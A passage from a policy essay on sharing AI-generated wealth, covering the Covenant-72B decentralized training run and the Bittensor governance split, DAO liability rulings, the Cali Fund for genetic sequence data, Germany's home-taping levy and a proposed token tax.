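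The second step made the run practical over ordinary internet connections. In each block of 4,096 changes, a contributor sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each change's rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, while the full block at normal precision would take 131,072, or 146 times as many. Contributors saved what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

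The contributors were strangers who might send junk or copy one another to earn crypto tokens, so the validator tested their updates. It measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update. It also compared the improvement on the contributor's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An honest contributor's update should help more with the assigned data, so a contributor whose update helped more with other data received a negative score.

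At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 were accepted in each round. CryptoSlate later described their equipment as standard consumer hardware, but few consumers own eight B200s. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can join on those terms. Cruz is developing a rival system, but the price alone supports the argument. If the rounds ran back to back, the training took about 80 days, and the accepted work would cost roughly $1.6 million at that rate. Most contributors were therefore probably businesses or fairly wealthy individuals.

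### Results and scale

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. They also compared it with INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralized model that only approved participants could help train.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
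| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 80.4% | 76.4% | 63.3% |

The two data-centre models that Covenant-72B roughly matched were old. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B, and LLM360 described K2 in a 2025 report. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. He adds that about 160 chips trained it at any one time, while a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands.

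By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, that comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The gap with Grok 4 is about the same as the one Epoch AI found for earlier decentralized runs at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after about five and a half years, in 2031. But decentralized projects may run out of computers first. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, well below today's frontier. A network with as much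 equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10²⁷. These comparisons suggest that decentralized networks have room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

Later runs have mostly tested new methods. Cruz's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training to save money after 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B used. The run split the model among machines with one older chip each, at $1.25 an hour, but was not yet open to outside contributors. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected machines. Pluralis went furthest in widening participation, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world.

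The best results came from a contest on the same part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how contributors took turns trying to improve the current best model from June to August 2026. A new version replaced it only if it reduced error by a statistically clear margin, which happened in 203 of 2,163 attempts. The winning model has only 8.6 billion parameters but scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B. So decentralized models can become much more useful without matching the compute used for frontier models, and a network might earn substantial money well before 2031.

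### Who gained from the run

Covenant AI can't charge people for using weights that it released under the Apache licence. The participants earned crypto tokens instead. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and crypto token. Under the current rule in Bittensor's *Emission*, 18% of a subnet's new tokens go to the subnet's owner, 41% to the contributors who do the work, and 41% to validators and the people who back them with deposits.

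| Party | Gain | Who could have signed a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | The owner's 18% | The company or its founder |
| Contributors | A share of 41%, according to their scores | Each contributor separately |
| Validators and their backers | A share of 41% | Each validator or backer separately |
| Holders of TAO | Any rise in its price | Each holder separately |

Suppose a subnet paid out crypto tokens worth $10 million. A 5% pledge from the owner alone would raise $90,000, while the same pledge from everyone who was paid would raise $500,000. The network as a whole is not in the table because it has no single account that receives these gains.

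The contributors would be hard to contact, though perhaps not impossible. The blockchain lists them by identifier, not by name, and an identifier can change hands. But each contributor had to upload its updates to its own storage at Cloudflare, an American company that presumably has billing details for its customers. A charity looking for signatories couldn't demand those records, though a court could.

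It is also unclear how much of this money counts as wealth created by AI. The money came from people who bought crypto tokens, not from people who used the model. If investors bid up TAO because they expected decentralized training to succeed, early holders could get rich even if nobody ever ran Covenant-72B. Much of their gain would then be a transfer from later buyers, who might lose everything they put in.

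### The April 2026 split

On April 9, 2026, a month after the report on the run, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Sam Dare, the company's founder, called the network's central promise, that no single entity controls it, a lie. Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control. He accused Steeves of suspending new crypto token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, and retiring its infrastructure. He also said Steeves timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company.

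Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments and no privileges beyond those of an ordinary TAO holder, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his holdings in the three subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism, and that he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

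The two accounts of the payments may be compatible. From November 2025 to June 2026, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much money people moved into it minus how much they took out. A big investor could therefore reduce the subnet's income by selling, without having any special power over the network.

Bittensor's own documentation partly supports Dare on the larger question of control. Its *Governance* explains that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control changes to the network's software, and that holders of TAO had no way to vote on the blockchain as of mid-2026. This doesn't prove that Steeves controls the keys, but he didn't answer that accusation. The *Governance Plan* describes a future system in which up to 32 reviewers, drawn from leading subnet owners and large investors, could block a change, so people who only supplied computing would still have no vote.

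Dare also had money at stake. *The Bittensor Schism*, from the Bittensor community outlet TAO Daily, reports that he sold subnet crypto tokens for about 37,000 TAO, then worth roughly $10 million, mostly in two transfers within hours of the announcement. CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits* reports that he sold before the announcement, which would have let him avoid the fall in price that followed. TAO dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours. Siam Kidd, a fund manager quoted by CryptoSlate, traced the whole affair to a quarrel over deleted messages.

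Whichever man is right, outsiders could name two people who had influence over the project and made money from it. If Dare had pledged 5% of his proceeds, he would have owed about $500,000 on that one sale. Neither he nor Steeves is known to have made such a pledge. Steeves also stayed involved after the split. The technical report on Teutonic-I lists him as one of its four authors, so both projects had publicly known organizers, even though their contributors may have been anonymous.

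### Whether an unorganized group can have a duty

Individual organizers may owe something, but it is less clear whether the contributors could owe something together. The philosopher Virginia Held addressed a similar problem in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), where a "random collection" means people with no method of deciding as a group, such as strangers in a subway car.

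In one of Held's examples, a passenger attacks another while the rest sit and watch, although together they could easily stop him. Held argued that the passengers are responsible for failing to act, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In another example, a building has collapsed on a man, and three passers-by could free him only by working together, but they disagree about how. Held thought that they might not be responsible for missing the particular rescue that would have worked, but might be responsible for failing to organize themselves and choose a method.

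Sharing AI wealth is more like the case of the collapsed building, because seventy contributors who each wanted to help the public would still have to settle how much to give, to whom and in what proportions. On Held's view, they could usually be blamed at most for not setting up some way to decide. Even that blame is hard to justify for Covenant-72B, because nobody in front of them urgently needed help and the sums were small. The case for blame would be stronger for a network that earned billions while putting many people out of work.

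Philosophers have since disagreed about who bears the duty in such cases:

- Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), argues that only agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it is organized enough to make decisions. Members of an unorganized group can instead have individual duties to take steps towards forming one that can act.
- Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), argues that a group can have an obligation without being an agent, and that this may be true even of humanity as a whole. The individuals in the group are agents, and they can respond to the obligation.
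- Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), argues that people in an unorganized group can hold a duty jointly if they are capable of acting together. She rejects Wringe's claim about humanity because billions of people don't have that ability.

Suppose the contributors to a very profitable training run all keep their money. Collins would ask whether each of them had tried to set up a fund or persuade the others to join one. Wringe could say that the group itself had failed in its duty. Schwenkenbecher would first ask whether they could have acted together, which is far more plausible for seventy people who share a discussion channel than for everyone on Earth. But on any of these views, a collector could not bill the group and would have to approach individuals or wait for them to organize.

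All this assumes that the contributors had no way of deciding together. One could object that the protocol, the shared set of rules that ran the training, gave them one. About every 21 minutes, it combined many strangers' work into a single change to the model. Contributors had accepted its rules by joining and could leave if they disliked them. Their departures mattered because lower participation forced the developers to extend the training schedule.

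The contributors coordinated without making decisions as a group, much as drivers who obey the same traffic lights avoid hitting one another. They had no procedure for proposing a different licence, changing the rewards or giving 5% to charity. They could influence the run only by the quality of their work and by leaving. By Collins's standard, they are probably not a group agent.

Covenant AI and the holders of Bittensor's three keys could influence whether the project shared its gains. For example, the company chose a free licence but could have chosen one that required payment. The keyholders could have changed the network's software to send a twentieth of all new crypto tokens to a public fund, and contributors who disagreed could have left. If anyone had a duty to make the project share its gains, these organizers are better candidates than a contributor who rented eight chips for a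 week.

### How courts have treated blockchain organizations

American courts have had to decide who is legally responsible for groups of this kind in cases about decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO typically use crypto tokens to vote on how to run a shared project, and many DAOs have never registered as companies.

One of them, Ooki DAO, ran a trading platform. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued it for operating illegally, and a federal judge in California held that it was an unincorporated association, which the agency could sue like a person. According to the court order published by the CFTC, the judge considered briefs from four outside groups, but the DAO itself never responded. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who defended the DAO in court would have identified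 themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

The CFTC won by default in June 2023. The court ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading (CFTC, 2023). Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) explains that the fine was the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. The court also ordered the companies that hosted the DAO's website and provided its domain name to help shut the site down. Baker McKenzie suggests that this may have been the only way to give the ban any effect.

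Shutting the website could stop the business, but to collect the fine, the agency would need to find assets that belonged to the DAO or members who were liable for its debts. It had done better with the platform's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, who settled for $250,000 in 2022 along with the company they had used to run it.

The case against Lido DAO went further towards making individual members pay. Lido lets people earn rewards on cryptocurrency they deposit. Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* recounts how an investor named Samuels bought Lido's crypto tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. Samuels sued the DAO and several of its large investors, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities.

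On November 18, 2024, a federal court in California let most of the case proceed (Winston & Strawn, *DAOs Watch Out*, 2024). Judge Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a for-profit business together as co-owners are partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership" (ruling quoted in The Defiant, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). Another federal court in California had reached a similar conclusion about a different DAO in 2023, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*.

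The Lido ruling distinguished between investors by their alleged role in governing the DAO. The venture capital firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly stayed in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took a meaningful part in governance. The court dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't allege that it had taken part, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains. DL News notes that at this early stage Samuels only had to allege a partnership adequately, not prove one.

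If courts applied this reasoning to Bittensor, they would probably look first at the keyholders, subnet owners and largest investors. A contributor who was paid for accepted updates but had no vote and no share in the business looks more like a supplier than a partner. Treating only the first group as partners would still help a creditor, because each general partner in California is normally liable for the partnership's entire debt. If a network owed $10 million, the creditor could collect it all from one rich partner without tracing seventy contributors.

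But the network would first have to owe the public a share of its profits. Both cases concerned alleged violations of existing law, and neither court ordered anyone to pay such a share. A pledge could create that debt, but a network that counts as a partnership would find it hard to make one. Unless the partners have agreed otherwise, California law requires all of them to consent to anything outside the ordinary course of business, which probably includes giving away a large part of the profits. One partner who refused or couldn't be found might block the pledge.

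The rulings also discourage participants from organizing. Collins would have the contributors create a decision-making body, but anyone who helps to govern an unregistered network risks becoming liable for its debts, so it is safest to take the money without voting. Legislatures can reduce this risk by letting networks register. Wyoming, for example, has allowed DAOs to become limited liability companies since 2021. Members of such a company can usually lose only what they put in, and the company can sign a pledge.

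### Recording each contributor's share

A network can also keep track of its owners from the start. Pluralis, the company behind the run on consumer chips, wants contributors to own part of the model they help train, in proportion to their work. Its method splits the model's layers among many machines, so no contributor needs to hold all of them. If nobody can assemble a complete copy, users have to go through the network, which can charge them and divide the income among the owners.

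In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jake Brukhman makes the commercial case for paying contributors. He argues that open models currently depend on companies willing to lose money, and that a large enough network could pay for its own models if contributors earned a return. Brukhman runs CoinFund, which invests in such projects. His argument also requires the network to keep its weights from leaking, because users could avoid paying if anyone published a full copy.

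The list of owners is the part that would help collect a sharing pledge. If 1,700 contributors owned equal shares of a model that made $100 million in profit, each would receive about $58,800. A 5% pledge would take about $2,900 from each, or $5 million in total, and the network could deduct it before paying anyone. With Covenant-72B, a collector would have had to approach each contributor after the crypto tokens had gone out.

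The order of these steps matters even more for a pledge with brackets, such as the Windfall Clause. A network that earned 3% of world product would owe 13.6% of its profit as a single signatory, but nothing if the clause applied to each of its 1,700 owners separately.

Being listed as an owner does not commit anyone to sharing, so the network would have to make the pledge a condition of joining. Anyone who later bought a share would have to accept the same deduction. The owners would also need a way to vote on how to spend the money, which would give them the decision method that Covenant-72B's contributors lacked. They could also vote to abolish the pledge, unless the rules required an outside charity's consent.

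The list might contain only blockchain addresses, which a court or tax authority would struggle to trace. But if the public's share were a flat deduction from the network's income, the network could pay it without identifying any owners.

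## Genetic data and home copying: collecting from users nobody can trace

A training network can set aside a public share before it pays its contributors, but no one can do this when people download a published model and run it on their own machines. Governments have faced a similar problem with genetic data that anyone can download and music that people taped at home, because no one could reliably trace the individual users. For genetic data, governments asked whole industries to pay voluntarily, while West Germany required tape recorder manufacturers to pay by law.

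### Why agreements over genetic data stopped working

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognizes each country's authority over the genetic resources in its territory. Under Article 15, a country can require its consent before anyone collects a plant or microbe, and the two sides are supposed to share the benefits on agreed terms. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set up a system of permits and contracts to put these rules into practice. For example, a drug company that wanted a Brazilian plant might promise Brazil a percentage of sales of any medicine it developed from it.

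This works only if Brazil knows who wants the plant and can refuse to hand it over. But scientists now often need only digital sequence information, such as the order of the chemical units in a stretch of DNA. They commonly put it in public databases, where a company anywhere can download it without contacting the country of origin. Makowska-Curran (2026), in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, notes that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their laws to sequence data, but that enforcement at the databases remains limited.

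Even a company that wanted to pay might not know whom to pay. Finding a useful enzyme can mean comparing thousands of sequences from many countries, and database records often omit where the organism came from. Countries could have tried to close the databases, but researchers everywhere depend on open access, and the treaty's members wanted to preserve it.

### What a company is expected to pay

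In November 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cali, Colombia, and adopted rules for the Cali Fund. The rules, set out in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), apply to industries that are likely to benefit from sequence data: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information services related to genetic data, including AI. The rules don't require anyone to work out which company used which sequence.

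A company in one of these industries should pay if it uses sequence data, directly or indirectly, and is large enough. It counts as large if its averages over the past three years exceed at least two of these thresholds:

- $20 million in total assets
- $50 million in annual sales
- $5 million in annual profit

The suggested payment is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide for Parties* lets the company choose. Public databases, universities and public research organizations don't have to pay.

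Suppose a cosmetics company has $200 million in assets, $400 million in sales and $30 million in profit. It exceeds all three thresholds. It could pay $300,000 based on profit or $400,000 based on revenue, so it would presumably choose $300,000. If its sales stayed the same but its profit changed, it would owe the following:

| Profit for the year | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Cheaper option |
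|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $30 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| None, or a loss | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |

The two options cost the same when profit is 10% of revenue. Above that margin, a company pays less by choosing the revenue option. Makowska-Curran found that most eligible pharmaceutical companies would pay on revenue, which would give the fund a stable income. In most other industries, payments would rise and fall with profit. A company like Cursor, with large sales and negative margins, could choose the profit option and pay nothing.

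The fund's rates are flat, so it avoids most of the Windfall Clause's problem with divided profits. Splitting an industry among more firms reduces the total collected only if some of them fall below the size thresholds or find the revenue option cheaper.

Because nobody traces each use, the payment is a percentage of the company's whole profit, however little of it comes from genetic data. If $3 million of the cosmetics company's $30 million profit came from products that depended on sequence data, its $300,000 payment would be a tenth of that $3 million. The company could also argue that it doesn't use the data even indirectly, and the rules don't define indirect use.

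A company that pays receives a certificate that it has shared its benefits fairly for that year. At least half of the fund's money should support the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest is mainly for conservation and scientific capacity in developing countries.

### What the fund has received

The fund opened in February 2025. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) lists $1,000 in contributions by the end of 2025, plus $6.95 in interest. The $1,000 came from a start-up, TierraViva AI (2025), which wrote to the treaty's executive secretary that it was too small to meet the threshold but wanted to show its support.

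The fund had received $7,085 by October 20, 2026, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The British company Prozomix had given $5,000 and the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085. Two others had pledged another $3,571. In a single year, the cosmetics company in the example would have paid more than forty times what the fund had received.

Makowska-Curran identified 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries and estimated that they would owe $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid. Her estimate excludes American companies because the United States hasn't joined the treaty. She estimated that realistic voluntary participation would raise $929 million a year. She cautions that voluntary schemes usually start slowly, but the fund's receipts over its first twenty months were less than 0.001% of that $929 million.

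The most obvious explanation is that nobody has to pay. The rules state what companies "should" contribute and invite governments to pass laws or offer incentives. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had such a law or was discussing one. Juliette Landry of the research institute IDDRI pointed out that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. The cosmetics company could afford $300,000, but its managers would have to explain to shareholders why they had volunteered for a cost that rivals avoided.

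Companies also want assurances about how the money will be spent, and the international pharmaceutical federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. Some of this may be an excuse, but the worry about paying twice is reasonable, because the rules leave national laws in place and only invite countries to align them with the fund. A company could pay the Cali Fund $300,000, receive its certificate, and still face a claim from a country that didn't accept the certificate.

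The fund's lack of money has also limited its ability to ask for more. According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), the fund could not set up its own secretariat in 2025 and relied on staff borrowed from the treaty's secretariat.

The treaty's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision from the meeting's president, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference. It also asked for views on what indirect use means and on basing payments on particular products. The fund could make early payouts only after it had raised $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries agreed on all the major texts and will meet next in 2028. Landry thinks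 it is too early to call the fund a failure because governments could still give companies a reason to pay.

### How German courts dealt with home taping

In the early 1950s, West Germans began using tape recorders to copy music from the radio and from records. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted payment. The copyright law of 1901 allowed people to copy works for personal use, so GEMA first had to show that home taping fell outside this exception. It sued Grundig, a leading manufacturer of tape recorders.

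In its 1955 Grundig-Reporter decision, the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, sided with GEMA. It reasoned that legislators in 1901 had not foreseen machines that let anyone make lasting recordings at home. The exception therefore didn't cover taping, and composers could demand payment even from people who earned nothing from their copies.

GEMA now had a claim against every household that taped protected music, but it didn't know which households those were. It first tried to inform buyers, and in 1960 the court held that manufacturers had to mention in their advertising that recording protected music could require permission. The notices made buyers aware of the duty but didn't help GEMA find anyone who ignored it.

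GEMA then tried to have sellers check each buyer's identity card and pass on the details. The court refused in 1964, in a decision known as Personalausweise ("identity cards"). A list of owners would not have shown who was taping protected music, and finding out would have required GEMA to investigate what people did at home, where the constitution protects their privacy. The judges indicated that GEMA could seek payment from the manufacturers instead.

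### The levy on equipment

The Copyright Act of 1965 turned this idea into a general rule. It allowed people to tape music for personal use, and in return gave rights holders a right to payment from the manufacturers and importers of the equipment. Only a collecting society could claim the payment, and the total could not exceed 5% of what the manufacturer received from selling the equipment.

Suppose a manufacturer sold 100,000 tape recorders for 400 marks each. At the maximum rate, it would owe 20 marks per recorder, or 2 million marks in total. GEMA could collect this from one company by checking its sales, whereas collecting from users would have meant finding up to 100,000 households. The manufacturer could add the 20 marks to its price, so users would still pay much of it.

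Manufacturers challenged the levy, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1971. The court accepted that it was fair to charge companies for making private copying possible, since they profited from the sales and could pass on the cost.

The levy was less accurate than a bill for each copy. A pianist who recorded only her own playing paid as much as a neighbour who taped a hundred records. Collecting societies also had to estimate whose music people were copying before they could divide the money. But when the charge is small, these errors may be preferable to inspecting people's homes.

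Germany has updated the levy as copying technology has changed. In 1985, it added blank tapes and photocopiers. Since 2008, the law has covered any type of device or storage medium that people actually use for private copying, and collecting societies negotiate the rates with industry associations. In the tariffs of the 2010s, the standard charge was about €13 for a home computer and €4 for one sold to a business. Companies and collecting societies spent more than a decade in court over the levies on computers and printers.

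In recent years, the levy on equipment and media used to copy music, films and other works has typically raised low hundreds of millions of euros a year. The amount varies because manufacturers sometimes settle several years' charges at once. Even €100 million would be more than ten thousand times what the Cali Fund has received since it opened.

### Limits set by the EU's Court of Justice

Under a 2001 EU directive, countries that allow private copying must ensure that rights holders receive fair compensation. The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in *Padawan v SGAE* (2010), a dispute over levies. Padawan, a Spanish company, sold blank discs and MP3 players. The collecting society SGAE demanded about €16,800 in levies on those sales from 2002 to 2004, without separating sales to private individuals from sales to businesses.

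The Court held that compensation must be based on the harm private copying causes to rights holders. A country may charge the levy to sellers of equipment, because private users are hard to identify and sellers can pass on the cost. It may also assume that private buyers use the equipment for copying, without proof that any particular buyer did. But it may not charge the levy on equipment that clearly isn't for private copying, such as discs a company buys to store its own records.

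For example, suppose a shop sells 600 discs to households and 400 to an accounting firm, and the levy is 20 cents per disc. The shop should owe €120 for the households' discs and nothing for the firm's. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court allowed countries to charge the levy on all discs at first if separating the buyers was too difficult, provided that buyers like the firm could easily get a refund. In this example, the firm would get back €80.

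*Copydan Båndkopi* (2015) concerned equipment with many uses, in this case memory cards for mobile phones. The Court allowed a levy even if copying was not a card's main function. The relative importance of copying could affect the amount, and a country could charge nothing if the harm was minimal.

In the United States, a levy that covered only specialized equipment missed much of people's music copying as they moved to computers and portable players. In 1992, Congress imposed the levy on digital audio recorders but left out ordinary computers. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, wasn't covered either, partly because it copied music from a computer's hard drive.

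Sales and storage across borders also make a levy harder to collect. In the *Opus* case (2011), a German online shop sold blank discs to Dutch customers without paying the Dutch levy. The Court held that the Netherlands still had to ensure that rights holders received compensation, even if this meant charging the foreign seller. In *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022), Austrian customers could store copies on a German company's servers. The Court held that private copies in the cloud also required compensation, but that Austria didn't have to charge the cloud company if the levy on customers' devices raised enough.

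### Voluntary and compulsory collection compared

Neither scheme depends on knowing what each user did. Their answers to the four questions differ most on whether anyone can make the payer pay:

| | Cali Fund | German equipment levy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an identifiable party? | Yes, large companies in certain industries, though their use of the data may be unclear | Yes, manufacturers and importers |
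| Did it promise? | A few companies have paid or pledged, and the rest have promised nothing | No promise is needed |
| Does it hold the gains? | It holds some, mixed with profits from other sources | It profits from sales, while households gain from copying |
| Can anyone make it pay? | No, unless governments pass laws | Yes, through the courts |

The Cali Fund arguably chose more suitable payers than the German levy did. A pharmaceutical company that profits from sequence data holds at least part of the gain, while a manufacturer of tape recorders never received the value of the music its customers copied. The German levy works anyway because the manufacturer can pass the cost on to its customers, who do benefit. This suggests that a collector can sometimes charge someone who doesn't hold the gains, if that payer is easy to find and does business with the people who hold them.

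The difference in receipts isn't a clean test of whether compulsion works. The German levy has had sixty years to develop, while the Cali Fund is less than two years old. The fund also must deal with companies in many countries and has no permanent staff. Germany's courts had recognized a claim against home tapers before the legislature created the levy, so manufacturers faced legal trouble even without it. Companies that use open genetic databases usually face no comparable legal threat.

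Whether payment is compulsory still seems to explain much of the difference. The companies' main objections to the Cali Fund are that rivals don't pay and that payment may not protect them from other claims. A law could address both objections within its jurisdiction by requiring every eligible company to pay and accepting the certificate as full payment. Better publicity or a new logo would address neither objection. A government acting alone would still put its own companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones, unless it also charged foreign companies selling in its market, much as Germany charges importers.

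The Cali Fund also asks for money now, while a company that signs the Windfall Clause accepts only a small chance of paying later. Companies may therefore be more willing to sign such a pledge, but it wouldn't bind a firm that first downloaded a model several years after the others had signed.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Published model weights resemble genetic sequences and recorded music, since people can copy them easily and use them in private. To learn what a self-hosting firm did with a model, a collector would have to inspect the firm's computers, much as GEMA would have had to inspect people's homes.

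AI hardware also comes from relatively few companies, which makes the German approach attractive. A government could place a levy on AI chips or computing without knowing who ran which model. Some chip makers already earn large profits from AI, and as with tape recorders, the companies could pass part of the charge on to users.

But people use tape recorders for a fairly narrow set of purposes, while the same graphics card can run an open AI model, play a video game or simulate the weather. Germany's charge on home computers shows that a levy can cover general-purpose equipment, but that charge averages only €13, and a larger one would cause more trouble when misapplied. The distinction in *Padawan* between households and businesses wouldn't help either. Businesses can reclaim a copying levy because they aren't making private copies, but a sharing scheme would be meant to cover users like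 a shipping firm that earns $10 million by running a published model.

The payment would also need a different legal basis. The copying levy compensates rights holders for copies that would otherwise infringe their rights, but a person who runs a model under a free licence already has the developer's permission. Authors whose books went into the training data might have a claim, though, as with the beneficiary-pays principle, it wouldn't justify payments to everyone else. Sharing the gains with the public would therefore need a tax. The *Padawan* limits wouldn't necessarily restrict such a tax, because they apply to compensation for private copying.

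There is also no obvious list of recipients. GEMA represents particular composers and publishers, and it can use broadcasts and sales to estimate whose music people copy. Nobody could make a similar estimate of how much each person in the world contributed to an AI model. But collecting societies don't always pay everything to individuals. In the Amazon case, the Court accepted that Austria could put half of the levy into social and cultural institutions, provided those institutions benefited the people entitled to compensation.

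The Cali Fund is closer to the problem of sharing AI wealth, because it has to divide money without tracing each contribution. Makowska-Curran found that the formula can decide who benefits. If the fund divided money by where the genetic data came from, most developed economies would receive 47.8% of it and African states only 6.4%, because wealthy countries have contributed so many of the recorded sequences. A formula that rewarded past contributions to AI training data might favour rich countries too, since they produce much of the text and code online.

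The president's draft for the Yerevan meeting would instead put half of early payouts into countries' conservation work and half into the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities. If the fund had $150 million, the countries' half would be $75 million. Of that, $15 million would be divided equally, $7.5 million would favour poorer countries, and $52.5 million would follow a biodiversity index. An AI fund could likewise pay people according to need instead of contribution, but its founders would have to agree on a formula, since existing rights would not provide one.

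The sums could be far larger too. At 5%, the maximum rate in the German law of 1965, a levy on NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for its latest quarter would raise about $5.4 billion, more than ten times what the German levy typically raises in a year. Few people would travel abroad to save €13 on a computer, but a company buying $1 billion worth of chips could save $50 million by putting them in a country without the levy, and its customers could still use them over the internet.

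## The token tax: collecting from AI use instead of from developers

A company could avoid a chip levy by moving its chips abroad, but a tax on what its customers buy would be harder to avoid. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens customers pay for. The money would replace some of the revenue governments would lose if AI took over much of people's work. They present the tax as a subject for research.

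Some technology leaders support the idea. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax.

### How the tax would work

The token tax is a percentage of what an AI company charges for tokens. If the rate is 10% and the company charges $1, it owes the government ten cents. Compute providers, the companies whose machines run the model, would work out how much tax each AI company owes and report it to the government. Large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes into training models or running them. The tax would go to the country where the user is, so a country with no AI companies could still collect it.

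A token tax can be collected without knowing who built the model. Suppose a host sells access to a model that unidentified people made by merging ten fine-tuned versions of Covenant-72B. A pledge would need those people's signatures, and a payment clause in a licence would have to carry over to every altered version. The tax needs only a record of the host's sales. The host owes it by law, without having promised anything, and can add it to its prices, so it doesn't need to hold much of the gain. Customers could avoid Moonshot's charge by switching from Kimi K3 to a model with a free licence, but they couldn't avoid the tax that way.

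An AI company might cheat by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. This can be hard to detect, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and many models produce reasoning tokens that outsiders never see. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks:

1. The compute provider compares the company's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a norm rate based on average use. If models of that type average 800 tokens per request, a company that handled a million requests would owe tax on 800 million tokens.
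3. As a last resort, the company must show auditors how its model generated the answers.

Researchers haven't yet made the first two stages reliable, so for now the tax would depend on the third. Companies with closed models would resist it to protect their secrets. Publishing the weights avoids part of this problem, because an auditor could download the model and rerun a sample of requests. But the requests might be private, and someone who fine-tunes the model might not publish their version. The government could also find it harder to set norm rates for open models, because it would need averages for thousands of altered versions.

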